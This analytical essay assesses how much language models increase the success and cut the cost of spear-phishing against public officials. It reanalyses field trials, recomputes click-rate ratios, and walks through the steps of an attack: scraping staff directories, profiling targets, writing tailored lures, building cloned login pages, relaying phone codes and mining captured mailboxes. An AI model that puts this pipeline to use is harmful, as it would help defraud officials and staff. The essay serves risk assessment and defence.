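# How much language models help spear-phishing of public officials: the measurements and their use in release decisions

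## How targeted phishing works and which steps a language model takes over

Phishing is a fraud in which someone sends a message under a false identity to get the recipient to open a link or a file, give up a password or send money. NIST, the American standards agency, writes in its glossary that the perpetrator "masquerades as a legitimate business or reputable person". Most phishing is generic, with one message sent to thousands or millions of people, and the sender profits from the few who respond. In spear-phishing, the message is tailored to the individual recipient.

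Tailoring a phishing email to its target takes research, and until recently a person had to do it, which kept spear-phishing rare. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can now read what is online about someone and write the email for a few cents. Public officials are an obvious concern because so much about them is public by law or custom. Researchers have only begun to measure whether the models make attacks on officials more successful. Companies that develop models have to decide how much weight to give this danger before they release the next one.

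### One town hall

At an invented town hall with fifty employees, the council's website lists the planning committee clerk's name, job title and email address, and it also carries the minutes she takes. In generic phishing, she and a million other people might get a message saying that a parcel is waiting. A spear-phishing message would be about the application her committee discussed on Tuesday and would appear to come from the applicant's architect. In both cases, the message's story and wording are called the lure.

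Suppose the attacker sends a tailored email to all fifty employees. Five emails bounce because the recipients have left, and nine of the remaining 45 employees open the link. The click rate is then 18% of emails sent or 20% of emails delivered, so a percentage is ambiguous without its denominator. Four of the nine go on to credential entry, typing their username and password into the attacker's imitation of the council's login page. Three of the four accounts also require a code from the owner's phone, which the attacker does not have. The fourth does not, so the attacker can log in. This counts as a compromise, meaning that the attacker has working access to an account or a machine.

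Uplift is the difference that a language model makes to an attacker's results, and its size depends on the baseline, which is the alternative the model is compared with. If everyone had received the parcel message, perhaps three people would have clicked, so the model gains the attacker six clicks over that baseline. If a skilled con artist had written all fifty emails by hand, perhaps eleven people would have clicked. Compared with the con artist, the model gets two fewer clicks but saves the attacker a good deal of work.

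### The steps of an attack

An attack starts with a list of addresses. A public body usually publishes one, and ordinary software can copy it, so a language model adds little at this point. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of automatic phishing on 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers, from TU Berlin and partner institutions, had the university's approval and gathered addresses from staff directories and department websites, as an outsider would.

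The next step is researching the targets. The Berlin group entered each address into a search engine and found public information for 4,010 of the employees (51.8%). The model then reads the pages, removes information about other people and condenses the rest into a profile. It cannot find unpublished information, so the other 3,731 employees could only receive generic mail.

Writing is the step that a model takes over most completely. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of tailoring. Messages at the lowest level reflect almost nothing about the recipient, those at the middle level fit the person's workplace or field of study, and those at the highest level draw on recent projects, particular interests and the names of collaborators. An attacker writing by hand can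 reach the middle level for a whole group with a single email. The highest level requires separate reading for every recipient, which takes little effort with a model.

To deliver a phishing email, the attacker also needs a server and a sender's domain, and a mail filter can judge those as well as the text. The university in the Berlin trial put the sending server on its filter's list of permitted senders, so the trial's delivery figures are a poor guide to what a criminal could expect. Czybik and colleagues also report that the university's commercial filter, when exposed to the attacks, flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. The wording evidently gave the filter almost no basis for detection. They add that the filter could have used the sender names, which recurred across the campaign. A model can keep varying the text, but the attacker still has to obtain new domains and servers.

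The recipient then either clicks or does not. The model's part is over by this point, and the rest depends on the recipient's habits, workload and training. The Berlin group and Heiding and colleagues both counted clicks but did not measure what happened afterward.

To collect a password, an attacker needs a page the target will trust, usually an imitation of one they know. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) tested how well 40 coding agents, language models that can create files and run programs by themselves, could build such imitations. Several models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI produced a working site in every attempt, while all the Llama models, which anyone can download, failed every time. No model needed more than about fifteen minutes. Malloy and Tegawende also scored how closely the sites resembled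 the original, on a scale from the worst copy in their collection to the best. Three OpenAI models scored above 90%, and nearly all the others scored below a third. These scores don't measure whether a council employee would type a password into one of the sites. The models are also about a year old or more, so their failures are a poorer guide to what current models can do than their successes.

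A fake login page that collects only a password does not give the attacker access to an account that also requires a code from the owner's phone. Some phishing pages get around this by asking for the code too and passing it to the real site immediately. Many systems also check links and downloads automatically, which is why, according to Malloy and Tegawende, a click alone is often not enough to compromise a system.

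Once inside, an intruder has to find something valuable. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Conventional scanning software found slightly more than 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its hits correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% correct. It also found material for extortion that no pattern search would, such as an executive's affair with a colleague. The scanning software cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, which is still less than a dollar per mailbox. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that automates extortion after a break-in, tailoring the ransom note to the victim's files, at about $0.70 a run.

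A language model helps most with research and writing, a good deal with making the fake page and searching a captured mailbox, and very little with delivering the message.

### Why officials are exposed

Unlike a private firm, a town hall cannot keep its staff list private for long, because residents need to know whom to contact about local services. In their advice to defenders, Czybik and colleagues say that universities and public bodies cannot feasibly remove names, roles and addresses, and can at most be asked to leave out unnecessary personal details.

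Elected officials publish personal details as well as their addresses. A councillor campaigning for election tells people where she grew up, which school her children attend and what she thinks of the bypass. Her speeches, votes and committee seats are on record. An attacker can find this material in one or two places, often already written up as a biography, but would have to search harder for it if the target were a private citizen.

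The third exposure is the hardest to reduce. Standard security advice tells people to be wary of unexpected messages from strangers, but handling such messages from constituents, journalists and contractors is a large part of an official's job. A finance office, for example, has to open invoices from unfamiliar companies. CISA's *FBI Releases PIN on Phishing Campaign against U.S. Election Officials* (March 2022) passed on an FBI warning about phishing emails disguised as invoices, which could steal the logins of election officials and other state and local staff.

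Security agencies treat prominence as a risk. The NCSC's *Advice for MPs*, from the British government's cyber security centre, tells members of parliament that their high profile makes an attack on them more likely. NCSC New Zealand's *Cyber security guidance for high-profile individuals* gives the same warning to elected representatives in local government. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight*, written for American election offices, says election officials are exposed because their role is public-facing. The Center also cautions that opportunistic mass campaigns use real names, logos and signature lines, which attackers copy from public websites. Receiving such a message therefore does not show that an office was singled out.

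### From 600 MPs to automatic research

*Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023), one of the first demonstrations of the technique, generated emails addressed to politicians. It showed that automated tailoring now required much less expertise. An older system, SNAP_R, wrote phishing tweets six times faster than a person, with a similar click rate, but it took real expertise to build and could write only short posts. Hazell, then at the Oxford Internet Institute, had GPT-4 write a small program that copied the Wikipedia page of every British MP elected in 2019. GPT-3.5 turned each page into a short biography, and the models then wrote individual emails for more than 600 MPs. Hazell's headline figure is a fraction of a cent per email, though the paper elsewhere puts GPT-4's emails at a few cents each. The key steps took a few hours, and Hazell had no formal background in security.

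In the sample emails, the sender poses as a constituent with a report to share, and MPs are expected to hear from constituents they don't know. The email from GPT-3, an older model, could have been sent to any MP, while GPT-4's included details about the recipient's earlier career and trade-union family. Hazell admitted that parts of the emails read as exaggerated or contrived.

Hazell sent none of the messages, so the demonstration showed what they cost and that they were somewhat plausible, but not whether any MP would have clicked. MPs were also the easiest possible targets to research, because every MP has a Wikipedia page and the biographies could be downloaded from a known list. The clerk in the invented town hall has no such page, so an attacker must first work out which of several people with her name she is.

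Early experiments did not test whether a language model could research its targets. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 112 people, who described their own hobbies and favourite brands in a questionnaire. The researchers settled on one shared email about a coffee chain. A year later, Heiding and a partly different team had a tool that researched targets on the web without human help, usually stopping after two to five sources.

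The team judged 88% of the tool's profiles accurate and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little useful information, and 4% described someone else. The two groups that received machine-written mail had 51 people between them, so the 4% amounts to two mistaken identities, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The team also gave the tool the affiliation and field that participants had stated when they signed up, which made it easy to pick out the right person even among common names.

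That makes the 88% too high for most private individuals, but I expect it to be about right for officials, because a council's website lists those two facts next to the email address.

*(The same goes for errors.)*

A mistaken identity matters less the more people the attacker is writing to. Carlini and colleagues make the general point that if a tenth of the attempts fail because the model invented something, the attacker loses a tenth of the takings and carries on. An attacker targeting one particular minister cannot tolerate such errors and will check the profile by hand.

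### Time and money per email

Heiding and colleagues put the running cost of their tool at about four cents an email. To measure the labor it saves, they did the same work by hand for four targets, collecting roughly as much information as the tool did. Research took an average of 23.5 minutes and writing another ten, for a total of about 34 minutes per target. Four targets is a small sample, but a larger one is unlikely to bring the average down to seconds.

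The Berlin group got a lower figure with much weaker models. It ran small open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without the developer's oversight, on a single graphics card. The whole process starts with an email address and ends with a finished email. The times below are the group's totals divided by the 4,010 people it covered.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Seconds per person |
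|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Up to five web pages | Text about the target | 14 |
| Profiling | That text | A profile | 13 |
| Choice of sender | The profile and a list of invented senders | One sender | 9 |
| Writing | The profile and the sender | An email | 10 |

Producing all 4,010 emails took about 50.5 hours, or 45 seconds each. Renting the card at an assumed $2 an hour would cost roughly $100, and the searches cost $20, for a total of about three cents an email. Reading about the targets took well over half the time, and writing the emails took less than a quarter.

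For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote 100 emails by hand, spending at most five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The machine was about nine times faster, but the researcher's emails drew more than twice the click rate. The manual times in the two studies, seven minutes and 34, differ mostly because the Berlin group set a time limit, while Heiding and colleagues worked until they had matched the tool. The fairer baseline depends on how much effort a real attacker would make, which neither study can establish.

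### Who becomes worth the trouble

The standard account of why most people never receive a tailored attack comes from Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, separates attacks by how their costs grow. In a scalable attack, such as spam, doubling the number of people costs less than twice as much. In a non-scalable attack every person takes fresh effort, so doubling the number doubles the cost. The reward has the same form in both cases:

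reward = N × Y × V

where N is the number of people attacked, Y the share who fall for it and V the average value taken from each. A spammer has an enormous N and can live with a tiny Y. As Herley put it in a talk that Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* reported, "you attack everyone as often as possible."

Herley's example is a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. An attacker who spends an hour at the minimum wage on each target reaches 386 people for the same money. Tailoring raises the success rate, Y. In an experiment Herley cites, it rose from 16% to 72%, a factor of 4.5, but the spam campaign's audience is nearly a million times larger. The targeted attacker has to make up the difference in V, the value of each victim, by choosing people who are worth far more than average and whose worth is visible from outside. Few people qualify. *The Plight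 of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* gives the example that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Everyone else is protected because individual attention would cost the attacker more than it earned. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing a dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the accounts would bring in.

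With a language model, adding personal details such as the names of a target's dogs costs three cents an email. Herley calculated that adding such details to the spam campaign would be profitable only if it cost less than $0.00002 an email. Three cents is 1,500 times that, so tailored email will not replace spam. But in targeted phishing, the $2,800 that once paid for 386 targets now pays for about 93,000.

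Suppose that one tailored email in a thousand compromises an account, a figure invented here for illustration. At 34 minutes an email and the average American wage, a thousand emails cost nearly $20,000 in labour, so the attack makes sense only if the account is worth at least that much. At four cents an email, the account has to be worth only $40. Few clerks' mailboxes would fetch $20,000, but a great many must be worth $40 to somebody, if only because colleagues and suppliers trust emails sent from them.

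Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who attack the general public need either costs that scale or an efficient way to find viable targets. When a public body's staff page shows who approves payments, attackers can use it to find viable targets for free.

Heiding and colleagues estimated hourly profits for automated and human attackers, but I do not find the contrast between them convincing. In their estimate, the automated attacker makes a profit of about $95 an hour and the human expert loses $2 an hour. This assumes that each successful fraud brings in $136 and that the attacker could otherwise earn the average Russian wage. It also assumes a 2.35% chance that a click leads to money, the middle of the values they took from marketing.

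The calculation counts thirty minutes of the expert's time for every recipient, but the expert in the experiment wrote one email and sent it to the whole group of 25. If the half hour is counted once, the expert earns about $80 an hour. The calculation also counts fifteen minutes for every generic email, although generic phishing sends everyone the same message. Automation has the advantage when recipients have too little in common for one message to suit them all, and Heiding and colleagues expect shared emails to fail on larger and more mixed groups.

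Their estimate of the starting cost is more useful. They put the work of building the tool at 260 hours, or $16,120, and found that it pays for itself after 2,859 targets if clicks convert to money at a high rate, 10,213 at a middle rate and 54,123 at a low rate. The invented town hall has only fifty employees, far fewer than even the lowest figure. But the attacker can reuse the tool on another town hall the next day, so a small staff offers no protection. Hazell's few hours of work suggest that a cruder tool would cost far less.

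Two things weaken the argument. First, someone still has to spend time turning access into money. Heiding and colleagues leave that time out of their calculations, which they acknowledge probably inflates the profits. Cheap searches of captured mailboxes reduce this work but don't eliminate it. Second, Herley also warns that the price falls when many attackers can produce the same goods, so a mailbox worth $40 today may be worth less once thousands are on sale.

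Carlini and colleagues also restrict the argument to attackers who want money, because they think states already have the people they need and would gain little from current models. The targeting of British MPs partly supports this. According to Computer Weekly, the government confirmed in 2023 that a group linked to Russia's FSB security service had been spear-phishing members of all parties since at least 2015, years before any model could have written the emails. An MP was already worth half an hour of an attacker's time, but the planning clerk was not, so a price of three or four cents should make the most difference for people in her position.

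## The field experiment on 7,700 employees of a public university

Tailored emails cost three cents each, which is cheap enough to send them to a planning clerk, but they help the attacker only if she is more likely to open the link than she would be with a generic parcel message. The largest test of this so far is a trial at TU Braunschweig, a state university in northern Germany. Czybik and colleagues, a Berlin group, sent one phishing email to each of 7,741 employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and student workers, and counted the clicks. These employees work for a public body, as the clerk does, but the mail they usually receive is different from a town hall's.

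Among comparable people, emails tailored by language models drew about 1.8 times as many clicks as generic ones. The headline figure of nearly three times overstates the effect of tailoring, because most of the generic emails went to a different kind of person.

### Who received what

Only the 4,010 employees about whom the web search had found information could receive tailored emails. Each of the other 3,731 received one of two generic emails, chosen at random.

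The researchers randomly chose 100 of the 4,010 people to receive emails that a colleague tailored by hand. They divided the rest into three groups of about 1,300 by the length of the profile the model had written. In each group, they randomly chose 200 people to receive generic emails instead, 100 for each version. The remaining 3,310 got emails tailored by the models. The 600 generic emails in this part of the experiment are the most informative generic emails in the study because they went to people to whom an attacker could also have sent tailored ones.

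Each generic condition used a single message. The hand-written one was a fake password reset for Nextcloud, the university's file-sharing service. The researchers adapted it from a template used in earlier awareness training. The other was an invitation to a survey about internal communication, which they chose from three drafts by GPT-4o. The tailored emails came from invented senders at conferences, training providers, exchange programmes and similar organisations, so most were some kind of academic invitation. The colleague who wrote tailored emails by hand used the same senders and the same kind of public pages.

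The researchers used three small models for the automated work: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) for extraction, DeepSeek-R1 (14 billion) for the profiles, and Phi-4 (14 billion) for choosing the sender and writing the emails. Small models had often produced badly structured emails in early tests, so the researchers trained Phi-4 further on invented profiles and emails from GPT-4o. All three models date from January 2025 or earlier.

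A week before the first phishing email, every employee received a notice that a phishing exercise was coming. The notice included a link to training material and instructions to delete anything suspicious without clicking, but no dates. The phishing emails went out over two weeks, during working hours, from a server that the university's mail filter was set to let through. Employees did not consent to the exercise and could not withdraw from it. The staff council required that clicks stay anonymous to protect people from reprisals, so the researchers could compare groups but could not trace a click back to the person and the profile behind it.

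### The click rates

The published click rates are 10.0% for emails tailored by the models, 24.2% for emails tailored by hand, 3.7% for the model's generic email and 4.1% for the hand-written generic one. Czybik and colleagues published the final version of the paper in the proceedings of the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026. They kept the headline figures from their January manuscript, which were the two rates for tailored emails and a combined 3.9% for generic ones. The manuscript also breaks the counts down by group. The rates in this table are clicks divided by emails delivered.

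| Email | Public information about the recipient | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by models | Yes | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by hand | Yes | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by model | Yes | 300 | 264 | 18 | 6.8% |
| Generic, by hand | Yes | 300 | 283 | 14 | 4.9% |
| Generic, by model | No | 1,865 | 1,471 | 47 | 3.2% |
| Generic, by hand | No | 1,866 | 1,635 | 65 | 4.0% |

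The first row gives 10.4%, but the paper reports 10.0%. The researchers got 10.0% by dividing 330 clicks by the 3,310 emails sent, but their other three headline rates use emails delivered, which is the denominator they say they chose. This small error makes tailoring look slightly less effective than it was.

Who received which email matters much more. Of the 3,653 generic emails that arrived, 3,106 (85%) went to people about whom the search had found nothing, and none of those people received a tailored email. They clicked on 112 of the 3,106 generic emails (3.6%), while people with public information clicked on 32 of 547 (5.9%). Both groups got the same two generic messages, so the difference must come from the people or their mailboxes.

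Idle mailboxes are one likely reason. The hand-written generic email failed to reach 12% of the addresses without public information and 6% of the others. The first group evidently had more dead addresses, and presumably also more mailboxes that accept mail that nobody reads. An email to one of those mailboxes counts as delivered but cannot produce a click.

### Comparing like with like

To isolate the effect of tailoring, the comparison has to stay among the 4,010 people with public information, where chance decided who received which email. The two rates are then:

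tailored by models: 330 / 3,177 = 10.39%

generic, both versions: (18 + 14) / (264 + 283) = 32 / 547 = 5.85%

The first is 1.78 times the second. To find out how far luck in the assignment could have moved that ratio, statisticians work with its logarithm:

ln(1.78) ± 1.96 × √(1/330 − 1/3,177 + 1/32 − 1/547) = 0.574 ± 0.351

Converting back gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.5, so the counts are reasonably consistent with any true ratio in that range. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the term 1/32, because only 32 people in the comparison group clicked. Tailoring brought 4.5 extra clicks per hundred delivered emails, with an interval of 2.3 to 6.8, whereas the headline rates imply about six.

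So tailoring by small models did work, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand trials. But the published factor of 2.74 lies outside the interval. It is the click rate of all tailored mail (354 of 3,276) divided by that of all generic mail (144 of 3,653). The tailored mail includes emails tailored by hand, and most of the generic mail went to people without public information. Czybik and colleagues write in their cost calculation that an attacker can expect the factor of 2.74 "for users with public information", but for those users it is 1.8.

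*AI Goes Phishing*, the August 2026 press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where part of the team works, gives two other figures. Its opening line describes the emails as three times as effective, and further down it gives a factor of 2.4. The 2.4 matches 10.0% divided by 4.1%, the rate for the hand-written generic email. It happens to fall inside the interval, but it has the same flaw as the 2.74.

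The larger figures measure the combined effect of changing the targets and the message. If an attacker switches from sending generic mail to the whole university to sending model-tailored mail to the people a search engine can find, clicks per delivered email rise from 3.9% to 10.4%, a factor of 2.6. Part of that gain comes from choosing better targets, since generic mail to findable people already gets 1.48 times as many clicks per delivered email as generic mail to everyone. Tailoring raises the rate by a further factor of 1.78. Choosing the targets requires a search engine but no language model, and it helps the attacker little against a council or a parliament, where nearly everyone worth writing to is already findable.

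The ratio stays close to 1.8 if the denominator is emails sent rather than emails delivered. Among people with public information, 5.3% of the 600 generic emails sent drew a click, compared with 10.0% of the tailored emails, a ratio of 1.9. The denominator could matter because only 88% of the model's generic emails to these people arrived, compared with 96% of the tailored ones. Assignment was random, so dead addresses can't explain a gap that large. Something about the generic mailing, perhaps its domain or its timing, must have kept emails from arriving.

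The ratio is less stable when tailored emails are compared with each generic email separately. They did 2.1 times as well as the password reset (interval 1.2 to 3.5) but only 1.5 times as well as the survey invitation (0.96 to 2.4). The second interval just includes 1, so on these numbers alone, tailored emails from small models may work no better than a well-chosen generic email from a better model.

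None of these intervals accounts for the choice of generic emails, and two messages are a small sample of the generic mail an attacker might send. The university's records provide another baseline from two 2024 exercises with password lures, in which 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked. Overall, the exercises drew 374 clicks on 6,259 delivered emails, or 6.0%. The tailored emails' click rate was 1.7 times as high. The people, the year and the messages all differed, so the agreement with the ratio of 1.8 is only mildly reassuring.

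The tailored and generic emails also differed in topic. The tailored ones mostly offered people something, such as a conference or a collaboration, whereas the generic ones asked them to reset a password or fill in a survey. Some of the tailored emails' advantage may therefore come from the invitation rather than the personal details. The researchers could have separated the two effects by sending some people an invitation written for somebody else.

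Answers to a questionnaire on the page behind the link suggest that the invitation mattered. Fourteen people who had clicked on model-tailored emails rated their motives on a scale with a maximum of 5. Curiosity averaged 4.0, and the wish to avoid trouble averaged 1.4. They also reported little pressure to click. Fourteen volunteers out of 330 people who clicked are weak evidence, but if they are typical, advice to look out for urgency and threats would not have helped the recipients of these emails.

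### Why long profiles drew fewer clicks

The gain from tailoring depended heavily on the recipient. The next table uses the researchers' three groups, based on profile length in tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes). The generic column combines the results for both generic emails.

| Profile | Tailored by models | Generic | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
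| Low (up to 476 tokens) | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 2.3 | 1.2 to 4.3 |
| Medium (477 to 656) | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) | 1.8 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| High (over 656) | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.2 |

For the low and medium groups together, tailoring doubled the click rate, from 6.0% to 12.4%. For the high group, it added less than one click per hundred emails. That group had only ten generic clicks, so the true effect could be anything from a substantial reduction to a doubling of the click rate, and the result doesn't show that tailoring has no effect on well-documented people. The drop in the tailored column is much more certain because it is based on 330 clicks and would almost never occur by chance.

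Czybik and colleagues had expected the opposite, since more information should allow a more convincing email. Their explanation is that the models handled long material badly and produced vaguer emails. To support it, they compared the wording at each stage:

- **From web pages to profile.** Profiles in the high group reused less of the wording of their sources. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the 60th percentile was 0.40 in the low group, 0.28 in the medium group and 0.20 in the high group.
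- **From profile to email.** A median of 18% of the profile's words reappeared in the email in the low and medium groups, and 17% in the high group.
- **Main terms.** The researchers also compared the fifteen commonest words in each profile and email. The overlap was 0.1 or less, on the same scale, for 65% of the low group, 62% of the medium group and 70% of the high group.

These differences look too small to halve a click rate. The second measure may even indicate the opposite, because 17% of a 700-word profile is 119 words, while 18% of a 400-word profile is 72. Unless the extra words were filler, the emails to well-documented people contained more material from their profiles than the emails to everyone else. The first measure doesn't match the click rates either, since it falls most between the low and medium groups, whose click rates were nearly the same. Because clicks were anonymous,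 nobody could check whether the vaguer emails within a group drew fewer clicks.

Better support comes from *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote phishing emails for 180 American workers from facts they had supplied about themselves. The emails had four levels of detail: the lowest used only the workplace, and the highest also used the person's name, duties, a coworker and a shared project. No real inboxes were used. The workers knew the emails were simulated and said what they would do with them. The odds of choosing to open the link rose by 28% with each level, so they roughly doubled from the lowest to the highest.

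Each worker judged all four levels, so differences in caution between people cannot account for the rise. The workers also named wrong or vague details as reasons for suspicion. That fits the Berlin group's account that accurate detail helps and that a model loses that benefit when it muddles the detail. Survey answers are a poor guide to how often people click at work, but a better guide to which of two emails they find more convincing.

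The rival explanation is that people with long profiles are harder to fool. Czybik and colleagues raise the possibility that these people know more about phishing or treat their email differently. If they were warier in general, they should also have clicked less on generic mail. They clicked on 5.5% of it, compared with 6.0% for the other two groups. This is only weak evidence against general wariness, because the numbers are so small that their true click rate could be half that of the others.

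This test would not detect wariness that is specific to invitations. Most of the tailored emails were invitations, and established academics get so many from dubious conferences that they learn to delete them. The same professors may have no such habit with emails that appear to be survey requests from their university.

Some long profiles may also have been wrong. The researchers sorted people by how much the model had written about them, a rough measure of how much public information exists. They mention that the model sometimes blended people with similar names. A profile that combines two people will tend to be long, and an email based on it will contain errors.

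For a well-documented official, such as an MP with a detailed Wikipedia page, it matters a great deal which explanation is right. If small models made poor use of long material or mixed people up, the official was protected by a weakness in the attacker's tools. Models have become much better at working through long documents since January 2025, so that protection has probably gone. If the recipients were warier, better models won't remove the protection, but it may not extend far beyond the professors. An MP can learn to spot one kind of fake but still has to read letters from strangers. Much of that mail goes to assistants, who have shorter profiles and don't automatically share the MP's caution.

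The flat rates for generic mail and the American survey both support the first explanation. Neither is strong evidence, but together they are reason enough for a prominent official not to rely on a long public record as a defence. The planning clerk would more likely be in the low or medium group, where tailoring doubled the click rate even with these models.

### Whether the results are a lower bound

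Czybik and colleagues describe their click rates as a lower bound on what a real attacker could achieve. BIFOLD also suggests that the true effect of tailoring is larger than measured. These claims need separate tests because a change in conditions could raise the click rate for tailored mail but raise the rate for generic mail even more. The attacker would then do better, but tailoring would matter less.

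The weakness of the models supports both claims. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, the researchers found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than their local models did. The models' emails also had much room for improvement, drawing 4.5 more clicks per hundred than generic mail to comparable people, while emails tailored by hand drew 18 more. Stronger models may already have closed this gap. In a much smaller trial, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* that automated emails did as well as those of human experts.

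There is little reason to treat the 24.2% for hand-written emails as an upper bound for better models, as Czybik and colleagues do. The researcher who wrote the emails had only seven minutes for each, and a model can read for longer than that at almost no cost. With only 99 recipients, the true rate could also be anywhere between about 17% and 34%.

The advance notice and the university's regular training are reasons to expect higher click rates among staff who had neither, but not a larger benefit from tailoring. People who expect phishing click less, and Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which staff who had received no warning clicked more. But they also argue that the university's training has worked against generic phishing and much less against tailored phishing. If they are right, untrained staff would click more on both kinds of email, but the increase would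 be larger for generic email, so the ratio of tailored to generic clicks would fall. The password-reset email probably got fewer clicks than an unfamiliar one would have, because it closely resembled emails that staff had seen in training. BIFOLD lists training among its reasons to expect a larger effect, but the researchers' argument implies that the effect would be smaller among untrained staff.

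The design also put the tailored emails at a disadvantage. GPT-4o wrote the generic survey invitation, which the researchers selected from three drafts. A much smaller model wrote the tailored emails, and nobody chose between versions. If the same model had written both, the advantage of tailoring would probably have been larger.

The main reason to doubt that the click rates are a lower bound is that a criminal's emails would have to get past the filter. A filter can recognise thousands of identical messages more easily than thousands of different ones, so it would probably block a larger share of generic emails than of tailored ones, which would increase the relative advantage of tailoring.

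The rates may also not carry over to organisations with different habits, as Czybik and colleagues accept. University staff expect invitations from strangers at other institutions, and the invented senders exploited that. Staff might be easier to deceive in a finance office that pays invoices from unfamiliar companies, or harder to deceive in an office that deals mainly with colleagues it knows.

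The 10% is therefore a reasonable minimum for a current model writing to university staff who have had no warning, provided that the emails reach the inbox. The factor of 1.8 is not a minimum. Better models should raise it, but it would probably be lower in a small town hall that has never run a phishing exercise, because the generic parcel message would work better there than it did in Braunschweig and tailoring would add less.

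## Language models against skilled human writers

In the Braunschweig experiment, a researcher's hand-tailored emails easily beat those of small, cheap models. Skilled writers are the hardest baseline for a model to match, but larger models come much closer. In other experiments with real recipients, larger models' emails have mostly drawn about as many clicks as those of skilled writers. People clearly beat the larger models only in experiments from 2023, in which the models worked from a single short request.

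### A tie at 54%

In 2024, Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists around universities, offering a $5 gift card. They randomly assigned each person to receive one of four kinds of email. The first was ordinary spam. The researchers wrote the second themselves, acting as the study's "human experts" and following guidelines that one of them, Arun Vishwanath, had published. For the third, the team's automated tool researched each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote an individual email. The fourth was produced the same way, but two researchers could correct the tool's work before the email went out.

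The counts below follow from the percentages in the 2026 journal version. The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small groups.

| Email | People | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 26 | 3 | 11.5% | 4% to 29% |
| Human expert | 24 | 13 | 54.2% | 35% to 72% |
| Automated | 26 | 14 | 53.8% | 35% to 71% |
| Automated, with human edits | 25 | 14 | 56.0% | 37% to 73% |

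The automated emails clearly beat the spam, with 4.7 times the click rate, though with only three clicks in the spam group the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.5 to 14. The automated emails tied with the expert's, but either could really be ahead by up to about 26 percentage points. A gap as large as the human writer's 14-point lead in Braunschweig could easily go unnoticed here.

A small formatting error could have changed the trial's result. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, the link extended past the intended words and covered the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as planned. Heiding and colleagues note that the difference could be due to chance, and it probably is. But if all 24 emails had been formatted correctly and 38% of recipients had clicked, the trial would have favored the language model.

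The human edits made no measurable difference to the number of clicks. The two researchers changed the text of 48% of the emails in the fourth group, usually by a word or two, and corrected the background research for 8%. They spent an average of two minutes and 41 seconds on each email. The group produced 14 clicks, as many as the group whose emails nobody checked.

All four rates are probably higher than they would be in an office. The recruits had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and did not know that the study was about phishing, so they expected messages from strangers. Many were students or researchers, and the expert's email offered them a place on a research project. The comparison between the groups is still fair, because everyone had signed up on the same terms.

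### How "54% against 12%" came to mean AI against people

In the summary of the trial's first version, Heiding and colleagues reported in a single sentence that the automated emails did as well as the experts' and 350% better than the spam, but only the comparison with spam has become well known.

It probably spread through Microsoft. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) cites the trial for the claim that automation can make phishing up to fifty times more profitable. A summary sheet from Microsoft gives click rates of 54% for automated phishing emails and 12% for "standard attempts". Both figures match the trial, so they almost certainly come from it. "Standard attempts" is a reasonable description of spam.

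Other publications then replaced "standard" with "human". The headline of PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* continues "than human ones", although the article quotes Microsoft's wording correctly. The email company Paubox told its readers that Microsoft had measured 12% for messages "written manually". VPNCentral's *2026 Spam and Phishing Report Reveals AI Surge* (2026) quotes another firm, Hunto AI, which gives the 12% as the rate for human-written phishing. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026) correctly compares AI phishing with "standard malicious messages", but presents the 54%, which came from 26 emails to volunteers, as a fact about AI phishing in general.

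Calling the spam "human-written" is badly misleading, even though a person presumably wrote it, because it suggests that a model is four and a half times as good as a human attacker. People who made an effort in this trial also got 54%.

Even as a comparison with spam, the factor of 4.5 depends on one message. The researchers started with real spam from their own inboxes, but email programs kept blocking it, so they toned the text down until it got through. The result was an invitation to a research workshop that charged a fee, and they had expected fewer than 5% of people to click. An attacker whose spam never reaches the inbox would gain more than that factor by switching to tailored emails, while one who already sends a competent generic message would gain less, as in Braunschweig, where the factor was 1.8 among comparable people.

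### How hard each side tried

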